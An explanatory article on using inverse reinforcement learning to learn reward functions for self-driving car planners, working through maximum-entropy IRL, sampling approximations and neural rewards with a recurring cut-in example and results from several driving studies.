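# Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: planning and safety assurance

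## Why a self-driving car's objective is learned from human drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from records of what they do. These methods produce a reward function, which scores a state, an action or a whole course of motion, with higher scores for better ones. In autonomous driving, the records are stretches of human driving, called demonstrations. The reward function scores the motions open to the self-driving car, or ego vehicle, and the part of the driving software called the planner chooses one that scores well. Engineers have usually written such scoring rules by hand, and the main reason to learn them instead is that writing them is difficult.

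### The planner's place in the software

Many self-driving systems divide the work among modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Perception finds objects and lanes in that data, prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning chooses how the car will move, and control operates the steering, throttle and brakes.

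*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes a common division of planning into three layers. Route planning finds the way to the destination, behaviour planning decides whether to follow, yield or change lane, and trajectory planning works out the motion over a short horizon. The review treats trajectory planning as an optimisation problem in which the planner finds the sequence of controls with the lowest total cost, subject to the vehicle's dynamics, limits on its state and controls, and the requirement that it stay in collision-free space. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so a learned reward can serve as the cost in this problem.

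Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when a car from the next lane cuts in 16 metres ahead of it, at 16 metres per second. DriveIRL, a planner that the self-driving company Motional used to drive a car on the Las Vegas Strip, would plan a response from the inputs that Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) list in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and steering; the type, position, size and speed of the other road users; a detailed map with lane centre-lines, road boundaries, traffic lights, crosswalks and speed limits; and the route, given as the lanes to follow. The planner also receives a short history, such as the past second. Its output is a trajectory, a list of future positions, headings and speeds at fixed time steps, which a lower-level controller then tracks. For the cut-in, one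 possible trajectory slows the ego vehicle to 16 metres per second over two seconds, and another brakes harder and sooner.

The planner repeats this choice many times a minute, because each movement of the car changes what its sensors pick up next. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) stress that a robot's components run at different rates. In their example of a small drone, the planner updates about 10 times a second and the flight controller about 200 times. They also note a shift toward end-to-end systems, in which one network maps sensor data to actions and the boundaries between modules blur. An end-to-end system still has to weigh one motion against another, but this weighing is easier to locate in a modular planner.

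### The cut-in as a decision problem

IRL usually starts from a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of making one choice after another under uncertainty. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines this process by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor.

A state describes the situation at one instant. It has to contain enough information that knowing the past would not improve a forecast of the future. For the cut-in, the state must therefore include speeds as well as positions, because a gap of 16 metres calls for one response if the other car is pulling away and another if it is slowing down. The state should also include the other driver's intentions, but no sensor measures them, so every practical state is an approximation. An action is what the ego vehicle does in one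 time step, such as braking at 2 metres per second squared. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after that action, including the chance that the other driver brakes. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

The reward function R gives a number to each state, or to each state and action together. What a policy should maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

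R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the present state, s₁ is the next, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The policy's value is the average of this sum over everything that might happen. The choice of γ matters in the cut-in. If both cars hold their speeds, the ego vehicle closes the 16-metre gap at 4 metres per second and hits the other car after four seconds, or 20 steps of 0.2 seconds. A collision penalty of 100 counts for about 82 at the moment of decision if γ is 0.99, but for only about 12 if γ is 0.9, and a small gain in speed could then outweigh it.

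### Why hand-set weights are hard to tune

The simplest reward function is a weighted sum of measured properties, called features, such as the gap to the car ahead. Even two features cause problems. In each of three possible responses to the cut-in, the self-driving car brakes immediately until its speed matches that of the other car, which holds its speed constant. Simple mechanics gives the smallest gap for each response, both in the original scene and in a tighter one where the other car enters only 8 metres ahead.

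| Response | Braking | Smallest gap, cut-in at 16 m | Smallest gap, cut-in at 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 4 m/s² | 14 m | 6 m |
| Moderate | 2 m/s² | 12 m | 4 m |
| Light | 1 m/s² | 8 m | 0 m |

Let the reward be the smallest gap in metres minus w times the braking. Firm braking scores highest if w is below 1, moderate braking if w is between 1 and 4, and light braking if w is above 4. An engineer whose passengers dislike sharp braking might choose w = 5 after watching the first scene, where the ego vehicle ends up a tolerable 8 metres behind. In the tighter scene, light braking also scores highest with this weight, and the bumpers touch. A separate penalty for very small gaps would fix this case, but it would need its own weight, as would the features for lane changes, pedestrians and the car behind.

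Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, which would have to trade off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and the number of lane changes. In practice, they wrote, people adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Arora and Doshi give the example of merging onto a busy highway. A reward of +1 for actions that reduce the speed difference with nearby traffic, and −1 for actions that increase it, captures one part of a good merge but leaves out the distances to the cars ahead and behind. At Motional, Phan-Minh and colleagues found that improving one area of driving by hand often made another worse. These are engineers' accounts, not measured comparisons of tuned and learned rewards,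 but they agree even though they come from groups up to eighteen years apart.

### Copying, practising or inferring

Behaviour cloning doesn't use a reward function. A network learns from recorded situations to output what the human did, as an image classifier learns to output a label. It needs no simulator and no theory of what the driver wanted. But when the network drives, its own errors can lead to situations that the training data doesn't cover. Suppose the human drivers in the data always braked early when another car cut in, and never came closer than 12 metres. If the network brakes slightly late and the gap shrinks to 10 metres, it has no example to follow. Its next output is unreliable and may bring the car closer still. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use.

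In the worst case, the copy never recovers from its first error, so every later step is also bad. If it errs with probability ε at each step while in familiar situations, the expected number of bad steps over T steps can reach εT(T+1)/2, compared with εT if errors did not affect later steps. For ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a thousand, the two figures are about 5 and 0.1. Real copies often recover, so the first figure is an upper bound.

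The problem dates back to the method's earliest use. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, learned from a human who never strayed far from the path, so its training data had no examples of returning to it. Later systems added such examples. Phan-Minh and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet (2019), which combined behaviour cloning with extensive artificial variation of the training data, and UrbanDriver (2021), which let the network drive during training so that it encountered the results of its own mistakes. They argue that their own planner had less need of these remedies because the trajectories it considers bring the car back toward the lane centre. That protection comes from the hand-built trajectory generator, not from the learned reward.

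In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function, and the system improves its policy by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Training therefore exposes the system to the results of its own mistakes. But it often takes thousands or millions of steps, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), and a car cannot learn by crashing on public roads. Most training happens instead in a simulator, whose traffic has to resemble real traffic. The faults of the hand-written reward also remain, so an efficient learner given w = 5 in the example above would learn to drive with its bumper touching another car's.

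Like behaviour cloning, IRL learns from demonstrations, but it uses them to infer the reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as asking how an expert acts versus asking why. A planner can then use the reward to compare motions that no human demonstrated. DriveIRL makes this comparison with maximum-entropy IRL, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

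The usual argument for learning a reward instead of a policy is that a reward carries over better to new conditions. Arora and Doshi note that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the reward stays valid. On a wet road, for instance, a copied habit of braking late becomes dangerous, but a preference for a 12-metre gap still makes sense, and a planner with data on the wet surface can calculate that it must brake earlier. This argument holds only if the inferred reward contains that preference. Many different rewards can explain the same recorded driving, and some of them will produce the human's choices only on dry roads.

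### Where the idea came from

Inverse reinforcement learning grew out of inverse optimal control, the problem of finding the cost function that would make a given controller optimal. Rudolf Kalman posed and solved a simple version in 1964, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, posed the problem for reinforcement learning in 1998, according to an entry on the discussion site LessWrong. He was interested in machines that learn from demonstration and in explaining the behaviour of people and animals, whose rewards nobody can observe directly.

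Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalised the problem for Markov decision processes. They characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms, two for when the whole policy is known and one for the more realistic case of a finite set of observed trajectories. The set of reward functions is large and even includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as widely as possible from its alternatives.

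Abbeel and Ng changed the goal. They wanted a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator, and they showed that this does not require finding the demonstrator's true reward. Their argument uses feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature that a policy collects. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. If a learned policy's feature expectations μ lie within a distance ε of the expert's μ_E, then for any weights w of length at most 1

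|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ ε,

so the two policies earn nearly the same reward whatever the true weights are. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights by reinforcement learning, and repeats until the margin is small.

They tested it on a simulated three-lane highway with moving traffic. (Phan-Minh and colleagues describe this experiment as parking-lot navigation in a static environment, but the original paper contradicts this.) The ego vehicle drove at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than every other car, and could steer into any lane or off the road on either side. It could not brake, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Fifteen features recorded its lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the authors demonstrated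 five driving styles for two minutes each, and the learned policy reproduced all five.

Not all of the styles were safe. The learned weight on collision was negative (−0.077) for the "nice" driver, who avoided collisions above all else, and positive (+0.234) for the "nasty" driver, who hit as many cars as possible. The method worked as intended in both cases, since it recovers what the demonstrator seems to want and has no independent standard of good driving. The highway results are also qualitative, because there was no true reward to measure against and the researchers picked each final policy by inspection. In a separate test on an artificial grid, where the true reward was known, IRL approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than direct copying needed. However, the features supplied in that test could express the true reward exactly, which designers can't assume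 in real traffic.

### Comparing a planner with a human record

Recorded driving is also convenient for testing planners. In open-loop evaluation, the planner proposes a trajectory for a recorded situation but doesn't drive the car, and the tester measures how far that trajectory lies from the human's. If the human braked moderately in the cut-in and the planner proposes firm braking, the difference counts as an error even though the planner's trajectory leaves more room. A planner that always brakes slightly late may score well, because each new test starts from the human's position and the effects of braking late never accumulate.

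In closed-loop evaluation, the planner controls the vehicle, so its actions affect the situations it faces later. Phan-Minh and colleagues used a simple version called log replay. The simulator places the ego vehicle at the start of a recorded scene, and the planner computes a trajectory. The ego vehicle follows this trajectory for one step of 0.2 seconds while the other road users advance to their recorded positions. The planner then plans again, and this repeats for ten seconds. Braking late at one step therefore leaves a smaller gap at the next.

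The other road users, however, repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle slows down more than the human did, the car behind may drive straight through it, where a real driver would have braked. For this reason, Phan-Minh and colleagues regard their safety score as a lower bound on real safety. That is fair for these rear-end collisions but doubtful in general. An ego vehicle that keeps longer gaps than the human did may tempt more drivers to cut in, and a replay cannot show those extra cut-ins. The simulator also moved the ego vehicle along its planned path without modelling its controller or dynamics, which sometimes made the ride look rougher than it would have been.

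Agreement with recorded humans is thus weak evidence on its own. The case for IRL in driving also depends on what a learned reward gives a planner that hand-set weights or a copied policy would not, and on what evidence would justify deploying that planner among drivers who, unlike the recorded ones, react to it.

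## How maximum-entropy IRL turns driving records into a reward

Matching the expert's average features, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does, doesn't determine how a car should drive. For example, a driver who meets the same cut-in many times can brake gently, brake hard or hold speed, with discomforts of 1, 3 and 0. If the driver's average discomfort is 1, the driver might always brake gently, or might brake hard one time in three and otherwise hold speed, which is much more dangerous. Any mix of these two habits also has an average of 1.

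A second feature, such as closeness to the other car, would separate these two habits. In real traffic, however, a car has far more possible trajectories than a reward function has features, so many patterns of behaviour still have the same feature averages.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated averages. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. For an average discomfort of 1, the maximum-entropy distribution assigns probability 0.44 to holding speed, 0.35 to braking gently and 0.22 to braking hard. This is the most even spread that one known average allows, and it becomes more specific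 as the engineer adds features.

A distribution also copes better with imperfect driving than Abbeel and Ng's search for the widest margin. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of IRL and its counterpart in economics, explain that the margin approach is weak because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the features always miss something the driver cared about. A probabilistic model can treat a clumsy manoeuvre as unlikely but possible. Ziebart and colleagues had data of this kind, the GPS tracks of 25 taxi drivers. They used them to predict turns, routes and destinations, according to Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

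### Deriving the formula and its gradient

Write ξ for a trajectory, f(ξ) for its features added up over time, and f̄ for the average features of the demonstrations. The problem is to find the probabilities P(ξ) that maximise

−Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ), subject to Σ P(ξ) = 1 and Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) = f̄.

The standard technique attaches a number, a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. Let θ be the list of multipliers for the features and μ the multiplier for the total probability. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) is zero:

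−ln P(ξ) − 1 + μ + θ·f(ξ) = 0.

Solving for P(ξ) gives

P(ξ) = exp(θ·f(ξ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ξ′)).

Z(θ) is the partition function, a sum over every trajectory ξ′ that the driver could have taken from the same starting state. The term θ·f(ξ) serves as the trajectory's reward. A trajectory is about 2.7 times as likely as another whose reward is lower by 1. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) states that the reward is a weighted sum because the constraints are on average features. The linear form therefore comes from the method and is not evidence that drivers weigh features linearly.

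The formula above gives a distribution over trajectories, with a single list of weights. Gammelli and colleagues describe the method as finding a distribution over reward functions, but that comes from Bayesian IRL, a separate method that starts with a prior belief about the reward and updates it on the demonstrations.

The weights θ are still unknown. The usual way to find them is to maximise the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrations ξ₁, ξ₂, … together:

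L(θ) = Σᵢ [θ·f(ξᵢ) − ln Zᵢ(θ)].

Each demonstration has its own Zᵢ because each starts from a different scene. The derivative of ln Zᵢ with respect to θ is Σ exp(θ·f(ξ)) f(ξ) / Zᵢ, which is the average of the features under the model's own probabilities. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

∇L(θ) = Σᵢ [f(ξᵢ) − Σ P(ξ | θ) f(ξ)],

or demonstrated features minus expected features. If people braked less sharply than the model expects, the weight on sharp braking goes down. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the averages match, and maximising likelihood gives the same answer as maximising entropy under the constraints. L is also concave in θ, which means that climbing the gradient cannot end on a false peak. A neural reward loses this guarantee. The formula and gradient remain in use: *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from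 both.

For a finite list of trajectories, the procedure is short.

1. Choose the features and calculate them for each demonstration.
2. For each demonstration, list the trajectories open to the driver from the same starting state, and calculate their features too.
3. Set the weights θ to zero or to small random numbers.
4. In each scene, calculate every trajectory's reward θ·f(ξ), take its exponential and divide by the scene's total to get a probability.
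5. Multiply each trajectory's features by its probability and add the results to get the expected features.
6. Subtract the expected features from the demonstrated ones and move θ a small step in the direction of the difference.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the difference is close to zero or the weights stop changing.

### Three ways to answer a cut-in

Suppose each response to the cut-in now has two features, discomfort and closeness, and the human brakes gently. Both features are undesirable, so the reward is −w₁ × discomfort − w₂ × closeness, and a larger weight means a stronger dislike. Because of the minus signs, the gradient becomes expected features minus demonstrated features.

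| Response | Discomfort, closeness | Probability at w = (0, 0) | At (0.5, 0.5) | At (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle brake (human) | 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Hard brake | 3, 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Hold speed | 0, 3 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

At weights (0, 0), every response has reward 0 and probability 1/3. The expected features are (4/3, 4/3) and the demonstrated ones are (1, 1), so the gradient is (1/3, 1/3) and both weights should rise. A step of 1.5 times the gradient takes them to (0.5, 0.5), where the rewards are −1 for the gentle brake and −1.5 for the other two. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.368, 0.223 and 0.223, so the gentle brake has probability 0.368/0.814, or about 0.45.

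The gradient at this point is still positive, about 0.27 for each weight. When both weights equal w, the gentle brake has probability 1/(1 + 2e⁻ʷ) and each part of the gradient is 1/(eʷ + 2), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. The weights grow without limit because the model fits a driver who always brakes gently perfectly only if it gives gentle braking a probability of 1, which no finite weights can do. Ten identical demonstrations would have the same effect. Some variety in the data stops the growth. For example, if the human brakes gently eight times in ten, brakes hard once and holds speed once, the weights settle at ln 8, or about 2.1 each.

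Engineers usually keep the weights from growing without limit by regularisation, which subtracts a penalty such as λ(w₁² + w₂²) from the log-likelihood. With the single demonstration and λ = 0.01, the weights stop at about 2.8 and the gentle brake has probability 0.89. With λ = 0.1, they stop at about 1.0 and the probability is 0.59. When data is this scarce, the engineer's choice of λ greatly affects how strong the driver's preference appears.

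### The same formula in economics

Economists arrived at this exponential rule from another direction. In their random-utility models, a person always picks the best option, but a researcher can measure only part of what makes it best. If the hidden parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the probability of choosing option a is

exp(r(a)/σ) / Σ exp(r(a′)/σ),

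where r is the measurable part of the utility and σ sets the size of the hidden part. This is the multinomial logit model, which Daniel McFadden used for single choices in 1973 and John Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. Rawat and Rust find the later form of maximum-entropy IRL nearly identical to Rust's model, and Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues present the IRL model as a special case of their random-utility version.

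Under the economic reading, a driver who holds speed in one cut-in out of ten may be responding to something the features leave out, such as the other car starting to accelerate, rather than choosing at random. If so, better features should make the learned distribution sharper, which an engineer can test.

Economics also helps explain a fault in the 2008 method when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that holding speed has reward 0 if the other driver pulls away and −10 if the other driver brakes, with equal chances, while gentle braking has a certain reward of −2. The 2008 method weights each outcome by its chance times the exponential of its reward. Holding speed gets a weight of about 0.5 and gentle braking gets e⁻², or 0.14. The model therefore predicts that the driver will hold speed with probability 0.79, as if the driver could choose the lucky outcome. Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking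 bias. Ziebart and co-workers corrected it in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL, which counts only the randomness in the driver's own choices. In this example, the corrected rule compares the average rewards, −5 and −2, and the probability of holding speed drops to 0.05. The three driving studies below don't face the problem directly because they give each trajectory a single outcome, but their results depend on that outcome being realistic.

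### Why the partition function is the hard part

With three trajectories, Z is a sum of three terms. A five-second plan with a decision every tenth of a second has 50 steps, and if the car had only ten possible actions at each step, Z would have 10⁵⁰ terms.

When the states are few and distinct, dynamic programming avoids the list. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm calculates

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)),

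where s′ is the state that follows action a. At the starting state, V equals ln Z. A second pass, forwards, gives the expected number of visits to each state and hence the expected features. The effort depends on the number of states, which suits route choice, where a state can be a road segment. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 application to Google Maps that used 110 million trips to fit 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16–24%. They know of no larger published use of IRL.

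The approach is impractical for a car moving among other cars. The ego vehicle and one neighbour each need four variables: position along the road, position across it, speed and heading. A grid with 50 values for each of the eight variables has 50⁸ states, or about 39 trillion. A much coarser grid would be manageable, but it would merge gentle and firm braking into one state.

A second remedy replaces the reward by a simple curve around the demonstration. In one dimension, let g be the slope of the reward at the demonstrated trajectory and −h its curvature, with h positive. The integral that defines Z then has an exact solution, and the demonstration's probability density is

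√(h/2π) × exp(−g²/(2h)).

Maximising this favours weights that place the demonstration near the top (small g) of a sharp peak (large h). This Laplace approximation needs no samples, but it covers only the neighbourhood of the demonstration. For a driver behind a slow truck, staying and overtaking may both be good options, but the approximation covers only one of them. It also assumes that the demonstration is nearly the best among similar trajectories.

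Other researchers keep only the single best trajectory under the current weights and treat its features as the expected ones. In the cut-in example, learning would stop at (0.5, 0.5), because the gentle brake already has the highest reward there, so the difference in features is zero. This keeps the weights from growing without limit, but it also means that the probabilities never influence the fit.

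### Sampling a set of candidates

In driving, it became common to generate a limited set of plausible candidate trajectories and add up the exponentials over that set alone. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with the alternatives on recordings of two American roundabouts from the INTERACTION dataset. The free-driving data contained 113 trajectories (80 for training and 33 for testing), and the merging data contained 233 pairs of cars (150 for training and 83 for testing).

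Their sampler first generates collision-free paths, then smooths them so that a car can follow them, and finally adds speed profiles. For a merge, it generates one group of trajectories in which the car yields and another in which it goes first. The reward for free driving has four features: the squared difference from the speed limit, squared acceleration along the road, squared acceleration across it, and squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). For merging, the researchers added two measures of how close the cars would come within the next second if they kept their current speeds.

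They tested this method against the Laplace approximation, the single-best-trajectory method and guided cost learning, which trains neural networks for both the reward and the policy. The errors below are average distances from the human's trajectory. "New road" means a merging location whose layout was not in the training data.

| Method | Free driving: error (new road) | Merging: error (new road) | Training time, free / merging |
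|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 m (0.74 m) | 0.066 m (0.072 m) | 6 / 5 min |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 m (0.90 m) | 0.14 m (0.16 m) | 60 / 90 min |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 m (0.89 m) | 0.14 m (0.17 m) | 1,800 / 1,260 min |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 m (46.70 m) | 1.53 m (4.69 m) | 40 / 30 min |

The clearest result is that the sampler saves time, because it generates all its trajectories once, in about a minute, while the single-best method solves an optimisation problem at every update. The gain in accuracy over the Laplace approximation is slight in free driving and larger in merging. The neural method performed poorly, but this is little evidence against neural rewards in general, since it had 80 training trajectories in one test and 150 pairs in the other, which Wu and colleagues suggest was too few. The candidate trajectories share the human's starting point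 and goal, so the small errors reflect only how well the methods predict the way the car reached that goal, not the choice of goal.

Sampling can distort the probabilities because near-duplicate trajectories count as separate options. If the generator in the cut-in example produced ten almost identical hard brakes, the probability of the gentle brake at weights (0.5, 0.5) would drop from 0.45 to 0.13, although the driver's real options had not changed. Wu and colleagues therefore divided the space of feature values into equal bins and resampled so that each bin held a similar number of trajectories. In free driving, this lowered the distance error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging, it raised the likelihood of the human trajectories but left the distance error about the same (0.067 metres without resampling, 0.072 with it).

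### One reward per driver, or one for everybody

Wu and colleagues fitted an average reward to all their drivers. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) asked whether individual rewards would describe drivers better. They used fifteen minutes of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 near Los Angeles, taken from NGSIM, a public set of American traffic recordings.

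Each of their candidates is a five-second polynomial curve that ends in the present lane or a neighbouring one, at one of eleven speeds from 5 metres per second below the present speed to 5 above. This gives at most 33 candidates. The features are speed, acceleration along and across the road, jerk, risk from the car ahead and from the car behind, collision, and the total braking that the manoeuvre forces on others. Risk falls exponentially as the time gap grows. The researchers fixed the collision weight at −10 because learning it made the model less accurate. The strongest safety preference in this reward therefore came from its designers.

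Huang and colleagues simulated each candidate to see what would follow from it. Unlike in plain log replay, other cars could react. Each repeated its recorded motion until the ego vehicle, or a car already reacting to it, came too close in front. It then braked according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula.

For 100 vehicles, the researchers measured the distance between the human's position after five seconds and the nearest endpoint among the model's three most probable trajectories. The average was 2.07 metres with individual rewards and 2.68 metres with one shared reward. Hand-written car-following and lane-changing rules gave an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99 metres.

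The test favoured the learned models over the simple rules, because the models had three attempts at each scene and the rules had one. It also favoured the individual rewards over the shared one. Each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers cut this into 50 five-second segments, 35 for training and 15 for testing. These segments total 250 seconds, so they must overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen test segment will usually share several seconds with a training segment from the same driver. The shared reward was learned from 150 segments of 20 vehicles and benefited much less from this overlap. Some of the difference between 2.07 and 2.68 metres may therefore reflect familiarity with the scene rather than a personal driving style.

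A planner on the road also has no recording of what the other cars will do next. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recorded futures with forecasts, the error rose to 2.32 metres with individual rewards but hardly changed with the shared reward, at 2.72 metres. The method was also slow, taking roughly 30 seconds to generate and score about 30 candidates for one scene, though the team did not try to run the work in parallel.

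### Using the planner's own trajectories

Some planners already generate thousands of trajectories each time they plan, so they don't need a separate sampler. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) used such a planner in a Volkswagen prototype. The planner uses a graphics processor to explore combinations of acceleration and steering, discards the less promising ones as it goes, and finishes each cycle with about 4,000 trajectories that include lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. The paper estimates Z by summing over these trajectories.

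A human's path never matches one of the 4,000 paths exactly, so the method treats the nearest ones as the demonstration. Seven of the reward's twelve features described the motion, including acceleration, jerk and the difference from the target speed. The other five concerned the road, including distance from the lane centre and from the curb. The recordings contained no moving traffic because the team drove in static surroundings with object recognition switched off.

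Rosbach and colleagues compared the learned rewards with one that a planning expert had tuned by hand. Starting from the expert's weights, IRL reduced the average distance between the planner's chosen trajectory and the human's by 22% on straight sections of a test route and by 4% on curves. Starting from random weights, which performed much worse to begin with, it reduced the distance by 73% and 43%. They conclude that learned rewards outperform expert-tuned ones. The 4% reduction is weak evidence for this on curves, and the comparison was uneven because the expert had tuned one reward for driving in general, while IRL produced separate rewards for straight and curved roads. During the playbacks that supplied the training data, the software also returned the car to the human's recorded position after every planning cycle, so training never included the effects of the planner's own drift.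 The study does show that a working planner can supply the samples itself and that an engineer can begin without well-tuned weights.

DriveIRL, the Las Vegas planner, later combined a candidate set with a neural reward.

### When the human's choice is missing from the set

Every sampled estimate assumes that the candidates include something close to what the human did. Suppose the generator in the cut-in example offers only the hard brake and holding speed, and the human again brakes gently. Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both write the training sum over generated trajectories only. With equal weights w, the "probability" of the gentle brake is e⁻²ʷ/(2e⁻³ʷ), or eʷ/2, which exceeds 1 when w is above 0.69. The weights keep growing until regularisation stops them, which with λ = 0.01 happens at 25, compared with 2.8 when the candidate set is complete. Adding the demonstration to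 the sum fixes this particular fault.

Other repairs introduce their own errors. Suppose the driver brakes gently eight times in ten, brakes hard once and holds speed once. If an engineer drops the eight gentle brakes because they have no close candidate, only the other two recordings remain. Every pair of equal weights explains these two equally well, so regularisation selects (0, 0), and a careful driver appears to have no preferences. If the engineer instead relabels each gentle brake as the nearest available candidate, and chooses the hard brake, the data shows nine hard brakes out of ten. The fit then puts more weight on closeness than on discomfort, a bias the driver never had.

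Real studies make milder versions of these choices. Rosbach and colleagues left out planning cycles in which the human's motion was too far from anything the planner could produce, which could exclude the sharpest evasive manoeuvres. Huang and colleagues replaced each human trajectory with a polynomial that had the same start and end, because recorded driving is too jerky to match smooth candidates. They acknowledge that their candidates may not cover every manoeuvre. For instance, no candidate closely matches a driver who brakes and then speeds up again within five seconds, because each candidate aims for one final speed.

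A candidate can also be in the set but contribute almost nothing to the estimate of Z. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of this by repeating the training with other cars fixed to their recorded paths. Some lane changes that a real driver would have made room for now ended in simulated collisions, so their probability fell to nearly zero and they dropped out of the estimate. The error on the training data fell slightly, from 1.57 to 1.53 metres for individual rewards and from 2.23 to 2.16 metres for the shared one. On the test scenes the error grew, from 2.07 to 2.15 metres and from 2.68 to 3.17 metres, so choosing a model by training error alone would have selected the worse one in both cases.

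## Neural, adversarial and driver-specific rewards

A weighted sum of features cannot express some simple preferences. In the earlier example, a car cuts in either 16 or 8 metres ahead, and the reward is the smallest gap minus w times the braking. The closer cut-in reduces the smallest gap by 8 metres whether the driver brakes firmly, moderately or lightly, so for any given w the three responses rank in the same order in both scenes. No value of w fits a driver who brakes lightly for the 16-metre cut-in and firmly for the 8-metre one.

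A better feature would be the shortfall below a comfortable gap, max(0, 8 − gap). If the reward is minus the braking minus twice the shortfall, light braking scores highest in the first scene, at −1. In the tighter scene, firm braking scores highest at −8, compared with −10 for moderate braking and −17 for light braking. An engineer could write this feature by hand, but would first have to work out that 8 metres is the right threshold. Many neural networks consist of units of this form, and training sets their thresholds and weights from the data.

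### A network in place of the weighted sum

Wulfmeier and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a neural network compute the reward R and kept the rest of the maximum-entropy method. The gradient of the log-likelihood becomes

∇L(θ) = Σᵢ [∇R(ξᵢ) − Σ P(ξ | θ) ∇R(ξ)],

where θ now stands for all the network's weights and ∇R(ξ) gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the reward of trajectory ξ. For a weighted sum, ∇R(ξ) is just the list of features, and the formula reduces to demonstrated minus expected features. For a network, backpropagation calculates ∇R(ξ) by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. This step needs no approximation, but the sum over trajectories is as hard as before.

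Suppose the network already has the 8-metre threshold but penalises each missing metre by only 0.5, and the human brakes firmly in the tighter scene. Firm, moderate and light braking have rewards of −5, −4 and −5, which give probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The model's expected shortfall is 4.4 metres and the human's was 2, so the gradient for the penalty is 2.4 and the penalty rises.

The network can also learn some of the features that engineers would otherwise define by hand. Wulfmeier and colleagues did this with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across a whole map to find spatial patterns. This works only if the states lie on a regular grid. Their method matched the best existing ones on a public benchmark and beat them on a new one, where the true reward depended on combinations of features. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous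 Surface Vessel* (2024) applies the same idea to ships, using one convolutional block to extract features and another to convert them into a reward map.

Grids suit driving less well. You, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning*, described highway traffic by the ego vehicle's cell and up to eight cells around it, each empty or occupied, on three kinds of road, which gave 960 states. They pointed out that earlier neural versions needed a complete model of how traffic evolves and rewarded only states, so they could not capture a dislike of braking itself. Their algorithms removed both limits. However, they left out the cars' speeds to keep the number of states small, so the same reward applies whether the car ahead is pulling away or slowing down.

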